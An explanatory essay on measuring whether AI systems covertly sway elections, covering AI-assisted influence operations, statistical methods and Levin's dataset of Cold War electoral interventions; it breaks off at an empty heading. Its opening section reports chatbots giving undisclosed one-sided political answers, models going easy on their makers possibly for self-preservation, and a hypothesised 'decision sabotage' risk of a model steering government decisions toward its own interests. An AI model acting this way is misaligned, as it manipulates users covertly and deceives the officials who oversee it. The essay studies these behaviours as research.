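# How to tell whether AI systems are covertly influencing elections and public opinion

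## What would it take to show that an AI system covertly influenced an election?

Influence is covert when the people whose political views or votes it affects cannot see its source or its political purpose. Governments, parties and businesses sought such influence long before computers, through planted newspaper stories, secret payments and fake citizens' groups. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, add to these methods by writing fluent text very cheaply, and related systems produce images, voices and video. Some voters also ask chatbots political questions directly.

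Fears about generative AI's effect on elections ran high in 2024, but research measuring that effect lagged behind. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the technology's harms to the information environment. Just over a third warned of damage to democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure any kind of impact, and none of them measured an effect on votes. They examined whether people could tell AI-made content from human work, how confident people were that they could, or how the content affected their memory. Political scientists face a similar difficulty when they study partisan electoral interventions, in which a foreign state deliberately helps or hurts one side in another country's election. Secret interventions are hard to find, and their effects are even harder to separate from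 everything else in the campaign.

### Three cases

The claim that AI influenced an election can describe three different situations, and investigators would look for evidence of each in a different place.

In the most familiar case, an operator (a person, group or state) uses an AI system as a tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with a street address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. ChatGPT's share of the work was small. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. In cases like this, the provider, the company that runs the model, has the best evidence because it holds the records of the model's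 use, while outsiders see only the posts.

A chatbot, or the ranked feed of a social media platform, can also lean to one political side without telling its users, and nobody need have planned the lean. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) calls the chatbot version "covert political bias": fuller engagement with one side's topics, extra caveats on the other's, a difference in tone. A user can rarely spot it in a single answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, first forced six models to pick a side on 220 contested questions, then asked for help with the same questions in the voice of a user who already leaned one way. On public policy three models went along with the user, one pushed its own side, and two mostly reached no verdict. Some replies argued one-sidedly against the user's stated position, and 85% of those did not disclose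 that the model had a position of its own. ("Position" here means only the side a model picks when a test makes it choose.)

The remaining possibility is that a model pursues a political aim nobody deployed it to pursue. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered a related risk it called "decision sabotage", in which a model used heavily in government shapes what reaches decision-makers to further its own interests. The company found no consistent propensity to do this in its model Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that it sees little of how governments use its models. Its later report still lists decision sabotage as one of eight risk routes, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out. Decision sabotage would influence officials rather than voters, and Anthropic describes it as a risk, not as something that has happened.

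From the outside, a model with its own political aim could look exactly like one with an accidental slant. Finke and Casper (2026) faced this problem in *Corporate Loyalty*, which studied the narrower subject of how models talk about the companies that made them. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers. The companies may have intended this, it may be a by-product of training (for instance, on employees' own writing), or the models may have developed the tendency by themselves for self-preservation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because all three would produce the same responses, and Finke and Casper ask the companies to investigate their own development practices.

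### What "covert" hides

An operator usually hides the source, sometimes even from the people doing the work. The Burke Institute's promoters told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic trace of Russian, and they connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. In another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in October 2026, local employees of a front think tank in Latin America apparently did not know they worked for a Russian group, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

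Hiding the use of AI is different from hiding who is behind a message and why. That think tank's supposed leader, Mia Clark, was an AI persona, so the operation hid both. But a party that runs an AI-made advertisement under its own name without disclosing the AI hides only the use of AI. That may be objectionable, but it is not covert influence in the sense used above. A tool can therefore recognise AI-made text perfectly without revealing the source or purpose of the message.

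Chatbot users know that they are talking to a machine and which company made it, but they cannot see whether its answers are slanted. They tend to take a one-sided answer as a summary of the evidence, when part of the slant comes from the model's training. If the slant is accidental, no one is hiding a purpose, but users still cannot see the source of the influence.

Published lists of "influence operations" use a looser standard. OpenAI's definition covers deceptive attempts to sway opinion without revealing the actors' identity or intentions, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also refers to efforts. Attempts can fail, so even a long list of them is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds.

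### Five links

To show that covert AI influence altered an election, an investigator needs evidence for five separate statements:

1. Something happened. Accounts posted the material, or a chatbot's answers leaned to one side.
2. Someone or something caused it. Showing who was behind an act of influence is attribution. For a slanted chatbot, the question becomes whether a company's choice, an accident of training or an aim of the model itself produced the slant.
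3. People came into contact with it. This is exposure, whether or not the contact changed anything.
4. Some of those people changed their views or votes because of it.
5. The collective outcome differed: another winner, another margin, another level of turnout.

Evidence is often lacking from around the third link onward. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video that appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was likely AI-generated. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a history of fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. So there is decent evidence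 for the first two links and some for the third, although it is not clear from the figure how many viewers could vote in Texas.

The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim when asked about it. This combines two of the cases, because an operator made the video and chatbots whose providers had no part in the operation repeated its claim. Storm-1516 may not have been targeting the chatbots at all. The evidence on exposure is also incomplete, since NewsGuard tested how the chatbots would answer but not how many voters asked them. The account has no evidence on the fourth and fifth links, and could hardly have had any, since it was published before the votes were counted.

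It is easy to mistake evidence for one link for evidence of the next. Suppose an invented city, Veldhaven, rejects a new tram line by 51,000 votes to 49,000, and researchers then discover 300 AI-run accounts that had posted against it. A newspaper names a local bus company as the operator, but its only evidence is that the company stood to gain. The newspaper also reports that the posts reached the whole city because they had collected 600,000 views, though a few thousand people scrolling past the same posts every day could produce that number. Finally, a survey finds that a quarter of voters remember the posts, and that 60% of these voted against the tram, compared with 48% of everyone else. The newspaper runs the headline "Bots sank the tram". The arithmetic seems to support the headline, since 12 percentage points of 25,000 people is 3,000 votes, and 1,001 switched votes would have saved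 the tram.

The headline could be false even if the survey is accurate. For example, the accounts may have posted mostly in groups for motorists, 60% of whom already opposed the tram, without changing anyone's vote.

Real documents also treat the spread of messages as evidence of influence. The OECD's *AI-Generated Avatars Spread Pro-Trump Disinformation Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes AI-made influencers as "actively shaping public opinion" and cites their spreading of political messages as the evidence.

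The word "impact" can lead to a subtler version of this mistake. OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute rates impact on a six-category scale devised by Ben Nimmo, who later joined the company as an investigator. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* explains that a Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media amplify it, Category Five when celebrities or candidates do, and Category Six when it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as an advantage that analysts need not measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. That is sensible for comparing operations in real time, but the scale records spread, which belongs to the third link. It can mislead even about spread. OpenAI gave a 4 out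 of 6 to an Iranian campaign that placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though CyberScoop notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. The scale also fits slanted chatbots badly, because private conversations do not go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* sets out to fill that gap.

Operators' own claims deserve even less trust, because people reporting to their bosses have good reason to report success. The Russians behind the Latin American campaign used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes operatives boasting of news coverage and a response from a member of the European Parliament.

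### Comparing the vote with one that never took place

The Veldhaven headline depends on a counterfactual, the result the city would have had without the 300 accounts. The accounts' effect is the difference between the actual result and this counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers use a stand-in, and most errors come from choosing a bad one.

The newspaper used voters who did not remember the posts as its comparison group. That group contained fewer motorists, and driving a car made people more likely both to see the posts and to vote against the tram. Confounding occurs when a third factor like this influences both exposure and outcome, making it look as though one caused the other. It is common in national elections because the people who see the most political content are rarely representative of voters. Lai and colleagues contrast a hospital, which can log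 each use of AI and each patient's outcome, with a democracy, where media, parties, platforms and the mechanics of voting all affect one another. They suggest asking narrower questions, such as how many people failed to vote because AI-made content sent them to the wrong polling place.

Selection bias can also cause errors, when the cases researchers study differ systematically from the ones they miss. Known influence operations are the ones that somebody caught, sometimes because the operators were clumsy. For example, the Burke Institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Slavic word for a traffic light, and OpenAI took this as a sign of machine translation. An operation with better translators may never be caught. Known cases therefore understate what such campaigns can do if skilled operators also persuade better, but overstate it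 if investigators mostly notice campaigns that have already attracted attention.

A randomised experiment removes confounding. Researchers could recruit 1,000 Veldhaven voters before the referendum, toss a coin for each to decide who sees the posts, and then ask everyone how they intend to vote. Because the coin toss is unrelated to who drives, the two groups would contain roughly equal numbers of motorists, and the unexposed group would give a fair estimate of how the exposed group would have answered without the posts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in which seven language models persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did. That is strong evidence that models can change people's views, but not that they did so in any particular election, where people may ignore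 the message, hear the other side an hour later or forget it by polling day.

### When a study finds nothing

Suppose that in the Veldhaven experiment 51% of the 500 people who saw the posts intend to vote against the tram, compared with 50% of the 500 who didn't see them. The estimated effect is one percentage point. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance, here from who happened to land in which half. With 500 people in each half, it is about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −5 to +7 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

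This interval includes zero, so the researchers could truthfully report that they found no statistically significant effect. It also includes four percentage points, roughly the effect needed to decide the referendum, since 1,001 switched votes are 4% of the 25,000 people exposed. The experiment therefore can't rule out either that the posts did nothing or that they caused the tram's defeat.

The experiment's weakness is low statistical power. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true effect were four points, an experiment this small would detect it about one time in four. With 2,450 people in each half, it would do so about four times in five. With 10,000 in each half, the same one-point estimate would have an interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points. The interval would still include zero, but it would exclude four points, so the researchers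 could say that seeing the posts, at least under the conditions of the experiment, does not move enough votes to have changed the result.

Finke and Casper's data include an informative null result of this kind. On their scale, a score of 1 would mean that a company's models are entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. Meta's models scored −0.003, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.012. For these stories and questions, that interval rules out a bias as large as OpenAI's 0.036, the smallest they detected in other companies' models. However, a model that recognised the test might have answered differently than it would in ordinary use.

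The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds measurable changes of belief in experiments but "little evidence" that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. We would expect little evidence if the effects were negligible, but also if they were real and nobody had run a study able to detect them. A shift of half a percentage point may be enough to decide a close national race. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, a Veldhaven-type experiment with a single yes-or-no question would need about 157,000 people in each of its two groups. Asking people for their views both before and after, on a finer scale, reduces that number but measures an attitude instead of a vote.

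## How do researchers establish that a covert intervention took place?

To estimate how secret interventions affect elections, researchers first need to know which elections had one. For a long time political scientists had no systematic list. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Dov Levin, 2016) introduced one, a dataset called PEIG that covers interventions by the United States and the USSR (later Russia) between 1946 and 2000. Most of them were secret at the time, so Levin had to work out long afterwards what had happened, who was responsible and what they wanted. These questions concern the first two of the five links, the act itself and its attribution.

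### What counts as an intervention

Levin counts a case as an electoral intervention when one or more states deliberately take specific actions, openly or in secret, to influence a coming election in another state. The intervening states must believe that the actions will help or hurt one of the sides. The actions must also carry, or risk, significant costs for the intervening states or the target.

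To apply the definition, Levin requires each act to meet two criteria. The intervener must have intended it to help or hurt one side in the contest for the national executive, and it must clearly have carried a significant cost. The cost can be immediate, such as money for a candidate's campaign, or potential, such as lost prestige if a public threat fails or damaged relations if a secret payment is exposed. Campaign funds, disinformation about a rival, campaign training for one party only and a threat to cut off aid all qualify. Photo opportunities with a foreign leader, ordinary election monitoring and praise for a candidate with no promise attached do not.

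In *'George Washington Must Go'*, the doctoral dissertation behind the dataset, Levin (2014) defends the question about cost partly because intent is hard to establish for free gestures, even though they can sway voters too. For example, NATO's members met in Germany a few months before the 2009 German election, which gave Chancellor Angela Merkel plenty of pictures with world leaders. They may have wanted to help her or to avoid insulting her, or they may have had trouble finding another date. A large secret payment to a political party is much harder to explain innocently.

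Intent matters even when an act has obvious electoral consequences. Britain, France and Israel timed their 1956 attack on Egypt for the run-up to an American presidential election, hoping that the United States would be less likely to stop them. Levin does not count the attack as an intervention because there is no evidence that the three countries wanted to change the election result. He also excludes attempts to wreck an election altogether, interference that began only after the vote, and the work of private citizens such as campaign consultants. At least part of the intervention must fall within twelve months of election day. A foreign power's regular yearly subsidy to a party counts only if there is clear evidence that some of that year's money was for the campaign.

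Levin codes a case as covert if every significant act in it was either secret or connected to the election in a way that the average voter in the target country did not know about. A new road, though visible to everyone, can be part of a covert intervention if voters do not know that a foreign government paid for it to win them over. Roads and other local projects seem to have been part of the interventions in Guyana in 1968 and Chile in 1964. If voters knew about any significant part of an intervention, he codes the whole case as overt, even if other parts stayed hidden.

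Levin cannot ask voters of the 1950s what they knew, so he assumes that the average voter knew about an act if the media described it as foreign meddling before the election. This works well for public threats, which are useless unless voters hear them. The method gives less clear guidance on secrets that leaked late or to few people. Levin codes five cases as covert even though they became public before the election was over, which is hard to reconcile with his dissertation's wording that voters must not have known until after election day.

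### From suspicion to evidence

Levin started with lists of suspected cases. For the United States, he took one from a book by William Blum, a critic of American foreign policy, and another from CIAbase, a collection of alleged CIA activities compiled by a former agent, Ralph McGehee. Both compilers had clear political biases, and some of their sources were doubtful or out of date, so Levin checked each case against better sources. He added cases from congressional investigations, declassified CIA histories, memoirs and historians' work. He also searched *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published collection of diplomatic documents, for cases the other sources had missed.

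For Soviet cases, Levin's main source was the Mitrokhin Archive. Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled archivist at the KGB, the Soviet secret service, spent twelve years writing summaries of its files and smuggled them to the West after the Cold War. For open interventions by either power, Levin searched the archives of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*. When he still had doubts about a case, he consulted documents in the US National Archives on two long research trips and asked experts on the country.

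A covert case entered the dataset only if Levin had at least one of four kinds of evidence:

1. An official admission by the intervening state, for instance in a government or congressional report.
2. Government documents from the archives, or reliable research that uses them.
3. Testimony from a reliable former official, on either side, who took part in the decision or the operation, or saw it in person.
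4. An account by a journalist known for very high-quality reporting and good sources inside the intervening government. Levin's example is Bob Woodward.

These kinds of evidence are not equally strong. A document written at the time can record both the act and its purpose. A retired officer may misremember the operation or exaggerate its importance, and readers usually cannot check a journalist's unnamed source. The rule sets a minimum and doesn't require two kinds of evidence to agree, so a case with one credible witness counts the same as a case with a full paper trail.

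Levin was stricter with CIA claims about the KGB, which he did not accept as sufficient evidence of a Soviet intervention unless a reliable Soviet or Russian source also gave some support. This is sensible, because an intelligence service has reasons to attribute too much to its rival.

Almost all of the evidence used to establish a covert intervention comes from people inside the operation or from their files. Researchers do not count a motive, a surprising result or a complaint from the losing side. The Veldhaven newspaper, which named the bus company because the company stood to gain, would have had no qualifying evidence.

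### Thailand, 1969

Before Thailand's 1969 parliamentary election, the United States secretly gave money to a Thai party, the UTPT. Levin relies on a memorandum of 7 February 1969 for the 303 Committee, the US government body that approved the payments. According to the committee's records, the money was meant to improve the party's chances in the election, so the payments meet the criterion for intent. They also meet the criterion for cost, since Levin puts the funding at millions of dollars. The exact sum was still classified 45 years later, so he had to judge from the context that it was significant.

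The memorandum is evidence of the second kind, so it is enough on its own to establish an intervention. But a document from Washington cannot show what Thai voters knew. To decide whether the intervention was covert, Levin checked later histories and media reports from before the election. Both indicated that the Thai public had not found out, so he coded the case as a covert American intervention.

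He never asks whether the money won the party any seats, and the case would count even if the party had wasted all of it.

### False accusations

Levin set a high standard of evidence partly because false accusations against both powers were common, and some were deliberate. During the 1953 West German election, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accused members of the rival Social Democrats of secretly taking East German money, though he knew this was false. The United States was openly helping his own campaign at the time.

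Officials who intervened in foreign elections have often said afterwards that they were only responding to the other side's interference. If that were the usual reason, both powers would often have intervened in the same election. Each time Levin confirmed an intervention, he made a special effort to check whether the rival power had also intervened, and he found the two backing opposite sides in only seven elections. Some officials may have sincerely believed in an intervention that never happened. In 1953, for example, some Americans feared a Soviet intervention in West Germany, but Levin considers those fears misplaced.

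Archives can also show that a plausible intervention did not take place. Levin's dissertation examines three elections in which the United States had important interests and seriously considered intervening but did not: Venezuela in 1958, the Philippines in 1965 and the planned Greek election of 1967. In Venezuela, the Eisenhower administration secretly offered help to Rómulo Betancourt, a leading presidential candidate, who turned it down. An investigator who knew about American interests and the secret contact with Betancourt, but not about his refusal, could easily have mistakenly recorded an intervention.

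### The count and what it misses

Levin found 117 interventions in 60 countries, 81 of them American and 36 Soviet or Russian. Of these, 64.1% were covert, and the share was similar for both powers. There were 937 competitive national elections for the executive in the same period, and the two powers intervened in 11.3% of them, or about one in nine. (Dividing 117 by 937 gives 12.5%, but seven elections had two interventions each, and four more interventions took place in elections that did not meet Levin's test for competitiveness.)

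The count of overt interventions is probably close to complete. Late in the project, Levin found another dataset, NELDA, that recorded foreign threats, promises and aid cuts around elections. PEIG already included every NELDA case that met his definition. He reports no comparable test for covert interventions, so the missing cases are probably mostly covert, and the true covert share is probably higher than 64.1%. If he missed 25 cases and all of them were covert, the share would be about 70%.

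Levin gives two reasons for trusting the covert cases he found. A careless search, he argues, would have turned up mainly overt interventions, which are much easier to find. He also argues that the known covert cases are not just an unrepresentative set of bungled operations, since only the five mentioned above, or 6.6%, became public before the election was over. Quite a few of the others came out later through defectors or investigating committees, which the agencies responsible did not control.

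The second argument is a good answer to one form of selection bias. Mitrokhin copied from the files of careful and careless officers alike, so his evidence did not depend on an operator making a mistake. But he could copy only what was in the files. Suppose an official arranged a payment by word of mouth, the favoured candidate lost, and nobody involved ever spoke about it. This should count as an intervention under Levin's definition, which covers failed attempts, but it would meet none of his four standards of evidence. His data would not distinguish that election from one in which neither power intervened. Levin accepts that he may have missed or miscoded some cases, and asks readers to tell him about them.

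Levin searched some countries' elections more thoroughly than others. Once he had confirmed an intervention, he gave special attention to the country's other elections, and in the Philippines and Germany he examined every competitive one. This is a reasonable way to find more cases, but it makes repeat interventions easier to detect than first ones. In his PEIG dataset, 44.4% of interventions are repeats by the same power in the same country, and some of that share may reflect where he looked.

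### Waiting for the archives

PEIG covers only two powers because their secrets are unusually accessible. Researchers usually collect data on international events from newspapers, which are of little use when most of the events are secret. To cover every possible intervener, Levin would have needed dozens of state archives around the world, many of them closed to foreign scholars. The United States declassifies more than most countries, and in the 1970s two congressional inquiries, the Church Committee in the Senate and the Pike Committee in the House, exposed much of what the CIA had been doing. For the USSR, Levin had the Mitrokhin archive, but he had nothing comparable for China, France or Britain. Under a 1947 agreement, the United States even needs Britain's permission to release American documents about their joint activities.

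An election for which PEIG lists no intervention may therefore still have had one by another country. Levin mentions Iran's probable intervention in Iraq in 2010 and interventions by Hugo Chávez, then president of Venezuela, in Peru and Nicaragua. He believes great powers carry out the vast majority of interventions, but this belief depends on the same patchy information about other countries.

Levin's dissertation contains some evidence that more open records are not the only reason the United States leads the count. The United States carried out 64% of the two powers' significant military interventions in the same period, close to its 69% of electoral interventions. A deployment of at least 500 soldiers is hard to hide, so the military figure should depend little on declassification.

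The dataset stops at the end of 2000 to give evidence about recent operations time to emerge. Levin did most of the work in 2011 and 2012, so even the latest cases had more than a decade to come to light, and those from the late 1940s had over sixty years. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends the data to 2014, again leaving a gap of about ten years. The series therefore ends two years before Russia's campaign in the 2016 American election.

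For the new version he also searched the earlier period again for cases he had failed to confirm or detect. The number of older cases added would directly measure how much a careful count can miss, but the abstract gives only the combined increase of 25.5% in years and 37.4% in cases, or roughly 44 additional interventions. PEIG 1.0 has a little over two interventions a year. If that pace continued, the fourteen new years would account for about 30 of the additions. The other 14 or so would be older cases, which would mean that the first version had missed about one in nine. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed pace. The new years would account for nearly all the additions at three interventions a year, but only a third at one a year.

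### Other counts

Researchers who define covert intervention differently produce different lists of cases. In *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, Nedal and Schramm compare several datasets of American covert action and note that scholars disagree about how much involvement a case requires. They describe Daniel Berger and colleagues' 2013 dataset as a list of cases in which the CIA removed a leader and installed a new one. Levin adds that it also covers operations to keep a leader in place, and that it includes only successful operations. It therefore excludes failed operations, however well documented they are.

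Levin objects that this dataset lumps coups together with electoral interventions, misses quite a few successful electoral cases and contains errors. For example, it treats the Greek coup of 1967 as American-backed, although most diplomatic historians who have seen the declassified documents now think the US government was not involved. Levin has a competing dataset, PEIG, to defend, but the choice of dataset does affect the results. He finds a statistically significant effect on vote shares with PEIG and none with the measure from Berger and colleagues.

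Lindsey O'Rourke's book *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) reports that she found 64 covert and six overt American operations between 1947 and 1989, partly through documents that the government released at her request. Only 39% of the covert operations replaced the leader they targeted, so a list of successes alone would include only about 25. According to Preble, the 64 include interference in elections, coups, assassination attempts and support for armed dissidents. Levin counts 53 covert American interventions over a slightly longer period, but the two totals measure different things, because O'Rourke includes coups unrelated to elections and Levin does not.

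O'Rourke and Levin also seem to disagree about how well governments keep secrets. According to the publisher's description of O'Rourke's book, most covert operations failed to stay covert, whereas Levin found that very few became public before the vote. Both can be right, because Levin's figure covers only exposure before election day, and an armed uprising is harder to hide than a payment to a party. Neither figure can include operations that are still secret.

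The datasets agree more on timing than on totals. Nedal and Schramm find that covert interventions in both Levin's and O'Rourke's data peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, fell to a low in the mid-to-late 1970s and surged again under President Reagan. Estimates of the share of the CIA's budget that went to covert action follow a largely similar pattern. These estimates are useful because they do not depend on anyone's decision about what counts as a case.

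Bubeck, Jäger and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do States Intervene in the Elections of Others?*, started from elections instead of suspected interventions. For each country, they randomly picked one election during the Cold War and one after it. They then listed the states and regional organisations that might have had a stake in each result, eight on average, and searched for evidence about each one. Obscure elections therefore got the same search as notorious ones, which avoids the unevenness in Levin's method. *Rules and Allies* (2019), a book by Bubeck and Marinov from the same project, ties each coding decision to specific passages in the sources, so other researchers can check the coding.

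Bubeck and colleagues also count more kinds of acts than Levin does. They separate support for a candidate from attempts to make the election itself more or less fair. Public endorsements were the most common type of intervention for or against a candidate, at 32%, compared with 25% for direct support such as campaign funds or propaganda. An endorsement without a concrete promise or threat would not meet Levin's cost criterion.

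The project's method has a serious weakness in detecting covert interventions. Its researchers relied on newspapers, the political actors' own publications, and scholarly books and articles, which report a secret payment only if somebody has already uncovered it. If the memorandum for the 303 Committee were still secret, the researchers could have drawn the Thai election of 1969 at random, read everything in print about it, and recorded no American support for any party.

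## How much do covert interventions change votes, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Scholars had long disagreed about whether foreign help for one side changes an election. Many historians of particular elections thought it made little difference or even backfired, while several intelligence specialists considered it decisive. The people involved are poor judges, since losing politicians have a motive to blame outsiders. Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian Communist Party, for example, blamed his party's 1948 defeat on "brutal foreign intervention". Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016) was the first statistical comparison across many countries. Levin used a list of interventions to compare elections in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) helped one side with elections in which neither did.

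### The regression

Levin used a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. His outcome is the incumbent's vote share, meaning the percentage of votes for the governing party or, in a presidential election, for that party's candidate. The factor he cares about takes the value 1 if the United States or the USSR (later Russia) helped the incumbent, −1 if it helped a challenger and 0 if PEIG records no intervention. In simplified form:

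incumbent's vote share = constant + *b* × intervention + controls + error

The number *b* is the effect of the help in percentage points. The coding assumes that help for a challenger lowers the incumbent's vote share by exactly as much as help for the incumbent would raise it. Levin leaves out the seven elections in which the two powers backed opposite sides, and five cases where it is unclear who the incumbent was.

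The controls cover other reasons incumbents do well or badly. Levin took them from a study of economic voting by Timothy Hellwig and David Samuels. They include the incumbent's previous vote share, economic growth, openness to trade, income per head, the number of parties and the region of the world. An extra 1% of growth per head, for example, is associated with about 0.4 points more for the incumbent. Gaps in the data reduce the sample to 698 elections in 121 countries. A country's first election is always excluded because there is no previous vote. Levin argues in his dissertation that foreign help achieves less in founding elections than in later ones, so excluding them may push the estimate up a little.

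The estimate of *b* is 3.19 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.23, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5.6. If the favoured side takes all its extra votes from one rival, the gap between them changes by twice the estimate, or more than six points. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024) describes the effect as a three per cent bump "over competitors", which readers could easily mistake for a three-point change in the gap. Levin calculates that moving 3% of the vote from winner to loser would have reversed seven of the fourteen American presidential elections from 1960 onwards, if the votes moved in the right states.

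The pooled result changes little with the details of the model. It is 2.98 points when Levin compares each country only with itself, and 3.12 when he leaves out elections with evidence of significant fraud. With a different set of controls, from a study by Mark Kayser and Michael Peress, it ranges from 2.9 to 3.4. American and Russian help seem about equally effective, at 3.1 and 3.3 points, but the Russian estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 2.8.

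### Covert help on its own

The pooled figure mixes secret payments with public threats, which could work differently. Levin therefore reran the regression with separate variables for overt and covert interventions. He added another variable for the ten overt interventions that also had a significant covert part.

| Type of help | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
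| Any intervention | 3.19 | 1.23 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Overt only | 5.42 | 2.28 | 1.0 to 9.9 |
| Covert only | 2.26 | 1.43 | −0.5 to 5.1 |

The interval for covert interventions includes zero, so this regression alone cannot rule out that covert help does nothing or slightly hurts the side it is meant to help. It also cannot rule out a gain of five points, which would decide many elections.

Levin ran eight versions of this model, and the covert estimate stays between 1.9 and 2.6 points in all of them. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in only one version, and at the 10% level in two others. The estimates are similar but imprecise, so small changes to the model can affect whether they are significant. If covert help really did add 2.3 points, a regression with this level of precision would find a significant effect only about one time in three.

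Exposure does not explain why Levin's estimate is smaller for covert interventions than for overt ones. Voters could punish a party when its foreign money comes to light, which would lower the covert average. But when Levin leaves out the covert interventions that became public before election day, the estimate is 2.0 points, still below the overt one.

Levin concludes that overt interventions are significantly more effective than covert ones, and his explanation is plausible. A great power can publicly promise or threaten more than any local politician could, and the message reaches everyone. A covert operation has to stay small enough for the government behind it to deny, so it may not provide enough help.

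The numbers support this conclusion less than they seem to. Only the overt effect is statistically significant, but that does not show that it differs significantly from the covert effect. The gap between them is about 3.2 points. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.28² + 1.43²), or about 2.7 points, and its 95% interval would run from about −2.1 to 8.4 points.

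A proper test also needs the covariance of the two estimates, a measure of how much their errors move together, which the article does not report. A positive covariance would make the estimate of the gap more precise. But for the gap to be statistically significant, the two estimates would need a correlation of about 0.7, which is high for variables that mostly describe different elections.

The gap between the overt and covert effects also depends on how Levin treats the ten mixed cases, in which candidates received both kinds of help. He gives these cases a separate variable, which has a coefficient of −10.1 and a standard error of 6.1. Levin suggests the coefficient is negative because these candidates were in unusually deep trouble. But under PEIG's own coding rule these are overt interventions, because voters knew about a significant part of them. When he counts them as overt, the overt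 effect falls to 4.4 points and the gap to about 2.0. It is reasonable to suspect that open help wins more votes than secret help, but the regression doesn't establish it.

### Which races get help

The United States and the USSR did not choose at random which elections to intervene in. If they tended to help candidates who were about to win anyway, perhaps to gain their favour, Levin would mistake the candidates' own popularity for an effect of the help. If they mainly helped candidates who were likely to lose, he would underestimate the effect.

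Levin's theory predicts that interventions will cluster in close races. A candidate who feels sure of winning has little reason to accept help that could embarrass them later, and Betancourt's refusal in Venezuela fits this. A great power also doesn't want to waste money on a hopeless candidate and antagonise the winner.

Levin's coding largely removes the bias that could arise because incumbents in close races are often weaker than usual. Suppose that foreign help is worth 3 points and that incumbents in these races are 2 points weaker than the controls predict. Incumbents who receive help then end up 1 point above the prediction, and incumbents whose challengers receive help end up 5 points below it. When the two groups are about equally large, as they are in PEIG, the regression in effect takes half the difference between 1 and −5, which gives the correct estimate of 3 points.

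The bias remains when the powers choose sides according to who is ahead. If they back whichever side is already 2 points stronger than the controls predict, the same calculation gives 5 points instead of the true 3, and if they back the side that is 2 points weaker, it gives 1. Either error is two-thirds of the true effect.

The controls cannot show which of these happened, because they do not include opinion polls from before the intervention. Before the United States intervened in Russia's 1996 presidential election, Boris Yeltsin was polling at 8%, the lowest of the five main candidates. Growth figures and an earlier election result capture only part of such a collapse in support.

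Levin tried to reduce the problem with coarsened exact matching, which makes the elections under comparison more alike before the regression is run. The technique divides each chosen variable, such as pre-election growth, into broad bands. It keeps an election with an intervention only if there is one without an intervention in the same bands, and vice versa. This left 139 elections in 68 countries. The pooled effect rose slightly, to 3.5 points with the first set of controls and 4.1 with the second. The covert effect was 3.2 and 2.8 points, significant at the 5% level both times.

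These are the strongest results for covert help in the article, and they count against the idea that Levin was just comparing landslides with close contests. But matching can only balance what the researcher has measured. If the CIA knew from private polls that a candidate was gaining ground, and growth and the other variables did not reflect it, matched elections would still differ in what matters most, how well the candidate was already doing. Matching also reduced the measured differences without removing them. Imbalance fell from 0.62 to 0.40 on an index where 0 means perfect balance and 1 means no balance. Levin accepts that matching cannot solve selection effects by itself.

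By Levin's own account, powers use open methods where they expect voters to respond well and secret ones where they fear a backlash. In West Germany in 1953, Adenauer pressed the Americans for public support. In Thailand in 1969, the party that received American money insisted on secrecy because "A leak would destroy them". The overt and covert averages therefore come from different kinds of electorates. Even if the gap between them is real, it doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had announced its payments in Thailand, where the announcement might have reduced the party's vote.

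### Help that nobody recorded

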